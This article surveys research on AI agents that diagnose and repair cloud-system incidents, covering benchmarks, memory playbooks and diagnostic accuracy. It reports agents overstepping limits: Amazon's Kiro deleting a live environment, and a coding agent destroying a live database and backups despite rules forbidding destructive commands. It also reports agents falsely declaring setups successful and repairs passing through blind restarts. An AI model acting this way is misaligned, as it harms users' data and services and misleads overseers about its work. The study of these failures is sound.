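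Papapanagiotou and colleagues also expect simple rollbacks to become riskier as AI speeds up coding. If dozens of changes have followed the last good version, going back to it may remove security fixes along with the fault. They recommend using flags to switch off only the faulty feature, or having AI write a specific repair. Flags have risks too, as Knight found when it reused one without removing the old code the flag controlled.

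*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of incidents in which Meta's servers suddenly rejected requests and programs kept shutting down. The symptoms were the same each time, but the cause could be a failure in another service, test traffic, a recent change or incompatible requests, and each called for a different remedy. Meta's Diviner system investigates incidents but leaves every repair to human engineers.

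Diviner searches past incidents for similar symptoms, but it may use them only to suggest causes and checks. It must support its conclusion with evidence from the current incident. Ghosh and colleagues give it short records of past outages that include the symptoms, the cause and the evidence that distinguished that cause from others. They withhold the full reports because these contain the eventual diagnosis and can bias the agent towards it. Diviner also treats a search that fails differently from one that finds nothing. If a query for error messages times out, it cannot conclude that there were no errors.

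In the incidents that Ghosh and colleagues could score, Diviner found the exact cause 45% of the time and pointed investigators in a useful direction 60% of the time. It did best on infrastructure and network faults, finding the exact cause in 55%, and worst on faults in experiment rollouts, at 25%. A language model scored the results, and Ghosh and colleagues compared a sample of its ratings with two experts' ratings.

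Another test compared the model Claude's performance on past incidents with and without Diviner's tools and stored knowledge. The full system scored 30% for finding the exact cause, 11 percentage points more than Claude alone, and took about half as long. This supports the system as a whole but doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rules about evidence.

In everyday use, engineers ended incidents about 52% faster when they had Diviner's help. The comparison was not randomised, and the incidents may have differed in other ways. Google ran a controlled comparison of a more limited aid, an AI-written suggestion about the cause, and found that it shortened incidents by 10%. Google's result is better evidence that the help itself made the difference, but because the two aids are different, it does not show that Diviner's true effect is smaller than 52%.

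Either kind of system can do only as much as its speed allows before engineers must act. Diviner typically took 7 minutes to produce a first useful hypothesis and 15 to reach a conclusion. At its average rate, Knight would have lost about $70 million in 7 minutes. Even with an agent that gives good diagnoses, someone would have needed to disconnect SMARS before the diagnosis was ready.

### AI agents that applied the wrong repair

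Anthropic's engineers have used its model Claude to investigate problems with Claude's own service. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about that work, Palcuie said Claude was very good at searching logs but still struggled to tell causes from correlations. In one case, according to daily.dev, it diagnosed a lack of computing capacity when the fault was in a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the model from repeating work. A broken cache can make servers do more work for each request, which looks much like rising demand. Adding servers might have relieved the symptoms without fixing the cache.

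In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, was interrupted. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times investigation, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Rebuilding a faulty environment is a standard repair, but a drastic one for a service that customers are using.

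Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says the interruption happened because an engineer set access permissions incorrectly, and that the same error could have caused the problem with any tool. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two accounts are compatible, because excessive permissions could explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to. Neither account identifies the original fault, so it is unclear whether Kiro misdiagnosed it or chose a dangerous way to fix it.

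The mismatch between problem and repair is clearer in an incident at the software company PocketOS, although the account comes from its chief executive, Jeremy Crane. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

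The mismatched credentials were no evidence that the stored data was at fault, and checking the volume's contents would have shown the danger. We can't tell from reports like these how often agents make such mistakes, because nobody counts the times an agent checks first and nothing goes wrong. Researchers can count both kinds of case in simulated incidents, where they choose the fault and can record every check an agent makes before it acts.

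## Cloud fault drills that score the diagnosis, the repair and the evidence

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 simulated incidents for AI agents to diagnose and repair. Each takes place in a working online application, such as a shop or a hotel booking site, made up of many small programs called services that send requests to one another. The researchers introduce a fault, such as a wrong network port or a disk that returns errors, while simulated customers use the application. The agent can read logs and measurements, follow a request from service to service, and change the system.

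The agent submits a diagnosis, then moves on to the repair without learning whether the diagnosis was right. A language model grades the diagnosis using nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and what it affects, and at least seven yeses are needed to pass. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's grade matched a human expert's on 95.

A separate program tests whether the fault has gone and the application is healthy. Clark and colleagues wanted a stricter test of repairs than whether an alert had cleared. In ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a script that simply kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the underlying fault.

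### A memory limit and a missing address

In one incident, a shop's frontend (the part that serves its web pages) was missing CART_ADDR, the setting that tells it where to find the shopping-cart service. As a result, requests to the cart failed even though every service was still running.

Clark and colleagues show how two agents responded. Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It saw that nothing had crashed, noticed that the product catalogue had a memory limit of only 20 MiB, and changed the limit. The carts still didn't work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran on GPT-5.4 and started by tracing the failing requests. It saw that they failed even though the services were healthy, and checked the settings of the frontend sending them. It found that the address was missing and restored it, and the shop recovered.

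Low memory limits are normal in these applications, so finding one is weak evidence that it caused the failure, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The two agents ran on different models, so their design may not explain the difference. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the same model as Stratus and also missed the fault, blaming the tracing software. Neither agent inspected the frontend in any of its runs.

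Clark and colleagues call this approach greedy, because the agent treats the first plausible abnormality as the fault and stops looking for others. Agents sometimes make this mistake even when they have the evidence to tell the possible causes apart. In another incident, a service kept crashing because the database it depended on had the wrong password. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, although they had seen that the network connection to the database worked while the application's own connection failed, which fits a password problem much better. In one run the agent mentioned the password several times as a possible cause but still blamed memory.

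### Repairs that worked after a wrong diagnosis

Each agent attempted every problem three times. The last column of this table, worked out from the published scores, gives the share of all attempts in which the repair worked although the submitted diagnosis was wrong:

| | Diagnosis right | Repair worked | Both | Repair only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 14.9% |
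| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 23.7% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 13.0% |

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 had the best repair rate, but 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Across all tests, including those with added disturbances, diagnosis rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% and repair rates from 40.4% to 78.5%. In May 2026, Clark and colleagues reported a lowest repair rate of 57.3%, but their breakdown by problem type already implied about 40%, which agrees with the revised figures from November.

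A repair can follow a wrong diagnosis in two ways. The agent may recognise a symptom and apply a remedy that happens to work, or it may see that the failure persists, change its mind and try something else. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. The last column therefore includes some cases in which the agent found the cause later, and overstates how often it never did. (Agents that treat simulated organisms show a similar gap between cure and diagnosis.)

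Repairs worked more often after a correct diagnosis (68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and the conditions) than after a wrong one (22% to 62%). Part of this difference may arise because faults that are easy to diagnose are also easy to repair.

Some failures sustain themselves after the trigger has passed, as when services keep resending requests that have timed out. In SREGym's versions, a bad setting combines with a cap on computing resources that produces no errors of its own. Agents reliably found the bad setting, but none worked out how the two interacted. Some restored service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services, which cleared the repeated requests. An agent that keeps memories between incidents could store this repair with an incomplete explanation.

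### What unrelated disturbances changed

Clark and colleagues tested every agent again with random disturbances, such as a slow network or an unrelated program that paused and restarted. The system introduced two disturbances every five minutes, and each ended by itself after two minutes. Diagnosis rates fell by about 10 percentage points for the three agents running on Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and by 2 points for the one on Kimi K2.5, whose rate was already much lower. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

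Clark and colleagues conclude that repair withstood the disturbances better than diagnosis. This was true of Claude Code and Codex, whose repair rates changed by less than 2 percentage points. But Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 often ran out of time, and its repair rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, a larger drop than in diagnosis.

Claude Code repaired about 76% of the incidents under both conditions. But with the disturbances, the share it repaired after a wrong diagnosis rose from 15% to 23%. A test that scored only repairs would have missed this change. Real systems could be harder still, because some large companies have applications with thousands of services, while SREGym's largest has 40.

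### Scoring the evidence behind an answer

An agent can also name the right cause without having checked it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure how often this happens. They introduced faults into two running applications, a small online shop called OnlineBoutique and a larger train-booking system called TrainTicket, confirmed that each fault had the intended effect, and recorded what the diagnostic tools returned. Agents choose their own queries and receive the recorded answers, so they all investigate the same incidents but cannot attempt a repair.

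Live tests such as SREGym lack this consistency, because the same fault can do more damage on one run than on another. Wang and colleagues also classify ORCA-bench, a 2026 test of agents' readiness for on-call work, as a live environment.

Cloud-OpsBench has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault, and two of its scores matter most here:

- Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent names both the faulty component and the type of fault correctly.
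- Evidence closure is the share in which the agent has observed everything needed to trace the symptom to that fault, whatever it then answers.

One case shows how closure works. Kubernetes, the software that manages these applications, uses labels to decide which running programs should receive a service's requests. The currency service was set to look for two labels, but its programs carried only one of them, so requests had nowhere to go. To close the case, an agent had to observe

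no available destination AND [the full configuration file OR (the required labels AND the actual labels)]

The file is an alternative because it contains both sets of labels. An agent that saw the required labels but not the actual ones could name the fault correctly and still fail to close the case.

These are the results of three models on OnlineBoutique:

| | Joint accuracy | Evidence closure | Right answer, incomplete evidence | Complete evidence, wrong answer |
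|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 9.2% | 21.7% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct answers lacked complete evidence. Qwen3-14B often collected all the evidence it needed but then drew the wrong conclusion. Longer investigation would probably not help it much, and a quarter of its queries already repeated earlier ones.

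Wang and colleagues read a sample of 100 investigations in which the agent reached the right answer but, according to the scoring, had not proved it. In 73% of them, the agent stopped at an error message or event that pointed to the cause, without checking the setting or component behind it. In 22%, the evidence still fitted more than one fault and the agent guessed correctly. In the remaining 5%, the agent had established the cause by a valid route that the scoring did not recognise.

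In one such case, a login service was trying to reach a database on port 34001. The agent saw that the connection failed and correctly answered that the port was wrong, but it never looked up the database's actual port, 3306. A stopped database would have produced much the same error. In another case, a service's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in the code, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

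Agents choose their answers from a list of components and fault types, which makes a correct guess easier. The closure score gives no credit to an agent that finds the cause by ruling out the alternatives. Wang and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that engineers should confirm the faulty setting before they change it. This is convincing for the database port, which nobody can correct without knowing the right number. But if the evidence already points to one safe repair, collecting the rest may only prolong the outage.

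Accuracy was much lower on faults with similar symptoms. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 diagnosed 87% of the faults classed as easy and 45% of the hard ones, which include overloaded machines and code errors that can look alike. On TrainTicket, it diagnosed 88% of the easy faults and none of the hard ones. An outside tool produced those hard faults by overloading programs or slowing the network. The tool left no explicit clue, so some of the faults may be nearly impossible to identify from the recorded data.

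### Blaming the component that reports the symptom

A service that logs an error may be working properly. In TrainTicket, several services share one database, and when it fails, the errors appear in those services' logs. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes blamed the services instead of the database. One model, Qwen3.5-Plus, named the right type of fault in 79% of TrainTicket cases but the right component in only 67%.

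In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) call this error confused provenance, which means blaming the component that observed a symptom instead of the symptom's true source. It is one of 16 reasoning failures they found by reading the reasoning of six open models, and they list it separately from anchoring on an early hypothesis. The two can occur together, because an agent can easily start with the component that has the most visible errors and look no further.

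Agents made a similar mistake with SREGym's disk fault. The disk returned errors when databases tried to read their files, and the databases crashed. In nine runs without disturbances, no agent identified faulty hardware. The agents blamed the application for handling the error badly, a cache for dropping connections, or customers for sending too many requests. None suggested checking the disk, though that is a standard response to this kind of error.

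Following failing requests, as Codex did in the shop, can lead from a symptom to its source, but it can also mislead. When Riddell and colleagues withheld alerts based on the records of calls between services, the models' diagnoses usually became more accurate, by up to about 7 percentage points. With the alerts, the models focused on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service ran on. The alerts were also numerous and often irrelevant. The models tested were open models released before 2026, so stronger ones may use the records better.

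### Free investigation and fixed procedures

Many developers have tried to prevent such errors by programming agents to follow set steps in an investigation. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five published agents of this kind with three simple systems on 90 incidents from eight public collections. Two of the simple systems, Codex and an agent that queries a database, let the model decide what to examine. The third, one-shot, gives the model a package of evidence and asks for an immediate answer.

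This table shows how often each system's first answer was a root cause, averaged over up to three mid-priced models from 2026. It also shows the share of calls to the model that the program made at fixed points, whatever the model decided:

| | Calls fixed by the program | First answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0% | 77% |
| Database agent | 0% | 73% |
| One-shot | 0% | 65% |
| FoA | 51% | 53% |
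| RCAgent | 35% | 49% |
| RCA-Agent | 29% | 43% |
| DecompRCA | 100% | 29% |
| mABC | at least 10% | 16% |

In one incident, a shop's inventory service could no longer receive requests, so it logged no errors. The cart service, which depended on it, logged hundreds of refused connections. The database agent noticed that the cart was failing, searched the logs and found that the inventory service was refusing the cart's connections. It then confirmed that requests to the inventory service had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none, and gave the right answer.

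FoA works from written procedures. It matched the incident to a general procedure with no step for reading logs, and identified the cart as the cause. mABC also ended its search at the cart. It follows the chain of calls that services receive, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving any.

Bi and colleagues note that their comparison does not prove that fixed steps caused the lower accuracy. Among the published agents, those with more fixed steps were not consistently worse. One-shot also did better than all five, even though fixed rules had selected its evidence, so freedom to choose what to examine cannot be the whole explanation. FoA may also have been at a disadvantage. Its designers select a procedure using the fault type given in the alert, but Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would reveal part of the answer. They also had to write most of the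 procedures themselves. Removing the fixed steps from one agent and retesting it would measure their effect more directly.

Even so, the inventory case shows a weakness of teaching an agent a fixed checklist. The agent has to choose the checklist from the symptoms, before it knows the cause. If a look-alike case leads it to choose the wrong one, it can follow every step correctly and never see the finding that tells the two cases apart. An agent can apply a checklist out of habit, just as it can a familiar remedy. The lists of possible diseases that helped doctors have less of this problem, because they suggest alternatives and leave the doctor to decide what to examine.

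Bi and colleagues suggest offering procedures as optional guidance. Wang and colleagues had tried something similar with three models, using material from GPT-5's successful investigations. Some agents received a guide to the usual checks and decisions for a category of faults, and others three complete investigations of incidents with similar symptoms. On OnlineBoutique, the examples raised average accuracy from 70% to 79% and evidence closure from 62% to 75%, while the guides raised accuracy by only 1 point and evidence closure by 2. One model's accuracy fell from 70% to 63% with the guide.

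On TrainTicket, the examples lowered average accuracy from 58% to 56%, while the guides raised it to 60%. Wang and colleagues point out that a successful past investigation of similar symptoms may leave out the check that the new incident needs.

Changing how the agent worked made a larger difference to the evidence it collected. With the same model, GLM-5.1, and the same query limit, a basic agent closed 38% of TrainTicket cases and Codex closed 81%. Codex was also more accurate, at 67% compared with 55%, but it processed about 60% more text per case.

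## An operations agent that stores and reuses its own repairs

Most AI agents that repair computer systems start each incident with no memory of earlier ones, although many faults recur. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) cites a finding that 36.2% of incidents with a recorded troubleshooting guide occur at least twice. An engineer who has traced an alert to an overloaded program can check for that fault first when the alert returns. An agent with a memory could save time in the same way, but it could also apply a familiar remedy to an incident that looks similar but has a different cause.

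*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Self-Defining Operator (SDO), an agent built at the University of Washington. SDO runs online applications on Kubernetes, repairs them when they fail and writes down what it learned. It is designed to reuse its repairs, but it must first confirm that a stored repair fits the current state of the system.

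### Playbooks and detectors

After each incident, SDO writes a playbook and a detector. A playbook contains instructions for recognising and repairing one root cause, and scripts that do parts of the work. A detector is a short program that checks for a symptom or a faulty setting and lists the playbooks that might apply. Detectors run all the time without using a language model, so SDO calls the model only when a detector fires.

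SDO keeps detectors and playbooks separate because one symptom can have several causes. A detector can name several playbooks, and over time SDO accumulated more playbooks than detectors. Its instructions require every playbook to include a "decide step", which tells the next agent what to check to confirm the cause and distinguish it from others with the same symptom.

The instructions also warn that the component showing the symptom may not be the faulty one. Agents often mistook one for the other in the cloud fault drills. The instructions forbid the agent to include any step it did not run or message it did not see, because an invented step could mislead later agents and spread as playbooks are merged.

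While SDO sets up an application, a separate agent called the health judge turns a human's description of a healthy application into tests, so some detectors exist before the first incident. These tests catch faults that have no playbook yet, and the repairing agent cannot change them to declare success early. In a trial with 11 applications, an agent working without the judge declared success every time, but only four applications worked. With the judge, all 11 worked, but the average setup time rose from 46 to 107 minutes.

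### From a missing ConfigMap to a narrower detector

Li and colleagues explain the process with a missing ConfigMap, a named set of settings that Kubernetes supplies to a program. A service that refers to a ConfigMap that does not exist may be unable to start. SDO would handle the fault like this:

1. A service keeps crashing. SDO has no detector for the cause, but a general health test fails and starts the repair agent.
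2. The agent reads an index of playbooks and finds none that fits. It thinks of a possible cause, works out what else it should see if that cause were right, and checks. Suspecting the configuration, it writes a script that lists the ConfigMaps the service refers to and reports any that are missing. One is.
3. It corrects the application's source files, installs the corrected version and keeps working until every health test passes.
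4. It writes a playbook for missing ConfigMaps, using placeholders instead of the names from this incident, and keeps the script. It also writes a detector that goes through every service and reports any reference to a ConfigMap that does not exist. SDO accepts the detector only if its code compiles and the playbook it names exists.
5. Later, a different service loses a ConfigMap. The detector fires repeatedly, which rules out a momentary glitch, and gives the agent the playbook and the names of the service and the missing ConfigMap.
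6. The agent checks that the ConfigMap really is absent. If it is, the agent follows the playbook. If not, it investigates afresh, as in step 2.

This detector is too broad. Kubernetes lets developers mark a reference as optional so the service can run without that ConfigMap, but the detector would report it anyway. When the agent finds no fault and uses no playbook, SDO logs a false alarm. The agent reads the log after later repairs and can narrow the detector, in this case by making it skip optional references.

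If one detector keeps leading to different repairs, the agent can split it into several, each for a single cause. It can also widen a detector that failed to suggest the playbook that eventually worked, or merge detectors that always fire together. SDO never deletes a playbook for lack of use, because a fault that occurs once a year may be the hardest to work out from scratch.

The optional reference also reveals a weakness in step 6. The ConfigMap is absent, so an agent that only repeated the detector's test would confirm the fault and repair something that was not broken. The agent also has to check whether the missing ConfigMap explains the symptoms. SDO instructs the agent to include this check in its playbooks, but how well it works depends on how well the agent wrote it.

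### Two hundred incidents with four kinds of memory

Li and colleagues tested SDO on 200 incidents made from SREGym's faults. They varied the affected service and details such as port numbers, and often combined several faults in one incident. They ran four versions of the agent on the same incidents in the same order, all using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One had no memory. Another received the five past incidents whose summaries were most similar to the current incident. A third read the summaries and chose which past incidents to consult. The fourth was SDO.

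| | Diagnosis right | Repair worked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Past incidents found by similarity | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Past incidents chosen by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| SDO | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

SDO's lead over the agent with no memory is about six incidents in 200, which could easily be chance. The 7-point loss from similarity search is also within the margin of error, which is about 9 points for two separate samples of this size, although testing both agents on the same incidents makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The fall to 43.4% is far too large to be chance. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a badly organised memory can harm diagnosis, but only weak evidence that a well-organised one improves it.

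SDO's clearer advantage was speed. As its memory grew, it resolved incidents faster than the other three, while the agent with no memory stayed at about the same speed. Speed matters because, as Ghosh and colleagues observe from their work at Meta, an experienced engineer may recognise a familiar failure before an agent does, and a correct diagnosis is of little use once someone has restored service.

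The similarity search failed because incidents with similar symptoms often ranked above incidents with the same cause. The memory also filled with near-duplicates, so the five results included fewer alternatives. The agent often recognized and ignored past incidents that did not match the current system, but sometimes they misled it. MamaBench's search for medical references had a similar problem, returning nearly the same passages for two patients with different diseases.

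A language model can judge relevance better than a similarity score can, but when the agent chose which records to use, it spent more and more time reading them because every incident added another. It sent out helper agents that repeated one another's checks, then reread the records they had flagged. Li and colleagues also noticed anchoring, in which the agent kept pursuing the explanation from an early match that looked relevant, even when later evidence pointed elsewhere. They do not separate the effect of anchoring from that of the extra reading, so the 29-point fall cannot be attributed to anchoring alone.

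### Tests on familiar and new faults

To see what the memory contributed, Li and colleagues let SDO learn from 50 incidents, froze its memory and gave it two sets of 30 new ones. One set repeated types of fault from the training incidents, but on different services or with different settings. The other contained only faults that SDO had never seen.

On the familiar faults, SDO's median time was 282 seconds, compared with 584 for the agent with no memory, and it processed less than half as much text. In four of the 30 incidents it fell back on open-ended investigation and was about as slow as the other agent. (The paper's abstract attributes the time saving to 11 applications, but the incident tests used four.)

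The time saving did not come with better diagnoses:

| | Diagnosis right | Repair worked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar faults, no memory | 70.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Familiar faults, SDO | 66.7% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| New faults, no memory | 63.3% | 76.7% | 56.7% |
| New faults, SDO | 60.0% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

None of these differences is larger than one incident. SDO may have gained no accuracy on familiar faults because many incidents combined several faults, and both agents sometimes found only some of them.

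The new faults are closer to look-alike cases. In nine of the 30 incidents, detectors suggested only playbooks that were wrong for the fault, and the agent inspected and rejected them all. SDO processed 17.7% more text than the agent with no memory but took about the same time, partly because it more often combined several commands in one script.

Nine incidents are too few to show that the agent is reliable. An agent that followed a wrong playbook 28% of the time would still handle nine such incidents without a mistake about once in 20 tries. Li and colleagues also did not choose the new faults to resemble the old ones, and in the other 21 incidents the detectors suggested no playbook. A harder test of SDO would pair each stored fault with another that sets off the same detector but needs a different repair, and count how often the agent wrongly applies the stored repair, a measure similar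 to MedEinst's trap rate.

Wrong suggestions are common even when the fault is familiar. Li and colleagues compared three ways of searching the same playbooks:

| | Suggested playbooks that were relevant | Relevant playbooks found | New faults with a false suggestion | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 8% | 40% | 100% | 64 s |
| Search by the model | 53% | 77% | 17% | 483 s |
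| Detectors | 48% | 73% | 30% | 11 s |

The detectors were nearly as accurate as the model and far faster, but about half of their suggestions were irrelevant. Li and colleagues explain that one symptom often matches several playbooks with different causes, so an agent can't tell from symptoms alone which playbook applies. An agent that trusted its detectors would often start the wrong repair.

### What the confirmation step contributes

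The experiments do not show how much of SDO's performance comes from confirming a playbook before using it. Unlike the other two agents with memory, SDO stores general procedures instead of full records, finds them with detectors, reuses tested scripts and keeps a summary of how the application fits together. Any of these differences could explain its better results. The agent that used similarity search also ignored many records that did not match the system, so some checking happened without SDO's playbooks. A direct test would remove only the instruction to confirm and count how many wrong playbooks the agent then applied. The model could also ignore that instruction, because no rule outside the model enforces it.

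Confirmation also cannot correct a playbook that names the wrong cause. In 15.5% of the 200 incidents, SDO's repair worked although its diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. As in the original SREGym tests, the agent was not told whether its diagnosis was right, so a playbook written after such an incident could pair a working remedy with an incorrect explanation. The playbook's decide step would then direct the agent to the wrong evidence. The mistake might come to light if the remedy later failed, but if the remedy kept working because it relieved the symptoms, SDO would log it as a success.

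### Stored procedures for the opposite goal

Experiments in other settings show that a remembered procedure can make an agent perform much worse. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) tested several agents on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks. One agent, Hermes, stores its actions from earlier tasks. On tasks that involved finding a living thing, it retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it step by step. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory succeeded. Across all the ScienceWorld tasks, Hermes averaged 48 and 56 with the two models, compared with 76 and 81 for the agent without memory.

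Instructions for melting lead and freezing tin have much in common, so a search based on general similarity can easily retrieve the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues' system, STRATA, also compares what each procedure does and what it acts on. If no stored procedure is similar enough to the task, STRATA retrieves nothing, because an agent is better off with no memory than with a misleading one.

STRATA also links procedures that do opposite things. When the agent retrieves the instructions for melting lead, it also receives the instructions for freezing tin, with a warning not to confuse them. Without these links, STRATA averaged 78.7 on ScienceWorld, slightly below the 80.6 that the same model scored with no memory. Hand-placed links raised the score to 89.8, and links created by a rule raised it to 96.7 because the rule found pairs that the researchers had missed. On WebArena, a set of website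 tasks with few opposite actions, the links added only 1.8 points, which supports the claim that they help by preventing the agent from confusing opposite procedures.

The ScienceWorld test had only 23 tasks, and all the models came from one family. A warning helps only if the model acts on it. The rule also relies on a list of opposites that Zhu and colleagues supplied, such as heating and cooling or creating and deleting. Nothing on that list clearly applies to finding a living thing, so the links might not have prevented Hermes's worst failure.

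Look-alike faults in a computer system are harder to link. A missing password and a memory shortage are not opposites, so someone has to learn from experience that they can cause the same crash. A log like SDO's could supply pairs of look-alike faults, since it records which detectors fired and which playbooks the agent then used.

An agent can also create a misleading memory by generalising too far. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a stored rule from ScienceWorld that a lighter, fire or oven may be needed to change a substance's state. The rule makes sense for melting but points the agent towards heat even when the task is to freeze something. SDO faces a similar risk when it replaces incident details with placeholders, because it might remove a detail that determined whether the repair was right.

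### Successful records that no longer fit

Coding agents can benefit from memories of quite different tasks. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories from coding benchmarks other than the one they were working on. With GPT-5-mini, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 52.3% to 56.0% with short general lessons, but only to 53.4% with full records of commands and results. The lessons helped mostly by encouraging good working habits, such as inspecting code before changing it. Passing on a specific algorithm accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit.

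Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that an agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three kinds of harm:

- The agent anchored on a memory that looked similar but had no bearing on the problem, and adopted its assumptions.
- A remembered way of testing gave the agent false confidence, so it relied on superficial checks and missed what the task required.
- The agent applied a good practice where it did not belong, and overrode the particular needs of the task.

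In one failure, an agent had to complete a program in C++ and retrieved a memory of creating a file in R, another programming language. It copied how that file had been written and replaced the project's existing files without checking how they were organised. In another, an agent used a sensible lesson about checking data and models before an expensive experiment to justify running a quick trial instead of the full training the task required.

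These results are consistent with SDO's success with specific repairs, because SDO looks for the same fault in the same kind of system, whereas Kim and colleagues deliberately took memories from unrelated tasks. This difference may also explain why simple similarity search worked better in their study than having a model choose or rewrite the memories. Advice to test code before submitting it suits most programming tasks, so retrieving the wrong advice usually does little harm.

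Records of past successes can also become harmful when the commands have changed. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 134 simulated household tasks. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 72.4% of them without retrieved memories but only 20.1% when given ten full records of earlier successes. A 72-billion-parameter version fell from 87.3% to 69.4%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 78.4% to 59.7%.

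The main problem was that the records came from an older version of the simulation, which used different wording for some commands. When the researchers corrected 19 of 877 lines, the two Qwen models completed 82.1% and 88.1% of the tasks. With records from the current version, the smaller model completed 79.9%, which was also better than without any records. Length mattered less, since cutting the records to about an eighth of their length raised the smaller model's success rate by only 3 points.

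These agents had the right plan and had not mistaken one cause for another, but they wrote some of the plan's steps in a form that the simulation no longer accepted. Stored repairs can go out of date in the same way. SDO therefore marks playbooks for review when a software update removes or renames something they mention, but it could miss a change that leaves the names alone.

### Storing the conditions for a repair

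One way to prevent such mistakes is to store each repair with a statement of when it applies. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether that statement helps. Its agent learns from failed actions in programming, mathematics and other tasks where software can check the answer. After a failure, it tries small changes from the same starting point and stores those that improve the result.

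Suppose a database query should find people aged at least 18 but selects ages greater than 18, so it misses everyone who is exactly 18. The agent changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and the checker confirms that this works. The agent stores the mistake, the correction, the evidence and the condition that the correction applies only when the request includes the boundary value. A later request for people strictly above 18 looks almost the same, but the stored correction would be wrong for it.

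On look-alike tasks of this kind, COUNTERMEM succeeded 49.8% of the time, compared with 36.4% for ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system that stores general strategies. Using a memory made the result worse in 11.8% of cases for COUNTERMEM and 27.6% for ReasoningBank. When Pu and colleagues removed only the stored conditions from COUNTERMEM, using a memory made the result worse in 34.2% of cases. This is the clearest evidence that stating when a remedy applies helps an agent avoid misusing it. SDO's evaluation has no comparable experiment.

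Pu and colleagues also shuffled the records so that proven corrections were paired with the wrong decisions. About 80% of the changes the agent made because of these records were harmful, compared with about 10% when the records matched the decision. The corrections were equally sound in both cases, so testing a remedy thoroughly on its original problem does not prevent this kind of harm.

*CAVE-Mem* (Li, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about long conversations and documents. It goes further by keeping its original answer unless a stored lesson suits the kind of text and the question, stays within the evidence and has helped in other cases. On 300 questions about stories, the system changed only 16 answers, and its average score rose from 38.7 to 39.4 out of 100. The gain is small, but it shows that an agent can reject most of its stored advice and still benefit from the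 rest.

In both studies, as in the causal reasoning tests, the agent already had much of the information it needed to judge a condition. But during an outage, a playbook may depend on a setting that nobody has checked, so the agent also has to know which setting to check and spend time checking it.

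## Simulated organisms that agents cure without finding the fault

A repair that works seems to confirm the diagnosis, and in a real system nobody may ever learn that the diagnosis was wrong. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) at the biotechnology company Relation Therapeutics avoided this problem by simulating organisms in which they knew every connection. They asked seven language models to find a hidden fault in each organism and then cure it. All seven scored higher on the cure than on the diagnosis.

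### Twenty genes and one hidden fault

Each organism is a computer simulation with 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three outside signals that act on the genes, and three measurable traits. The simulation repeats this calculation for every gene until the activities settle:

new activity = σ(β × (weighted activity of the other genes + signals + the gene's own bias)) + noise

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β sets its steepness. A positive weight means one gene activates another, and a negative weight means it holds the other back. Because of the curve, changing two genes together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

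The fault is a gene stuck at high or low activity, or a signal stuck on. There are 43 possible faults if all the genes are visible. An agent can block a gene, boost it to its maximum, dampen it or switch on a signal, then see how the traits respond. It can run 31 experiments, enough to try every gene and signal once with eight left over. The genes have invented names such as G012, so the agent cannot look up what they do.

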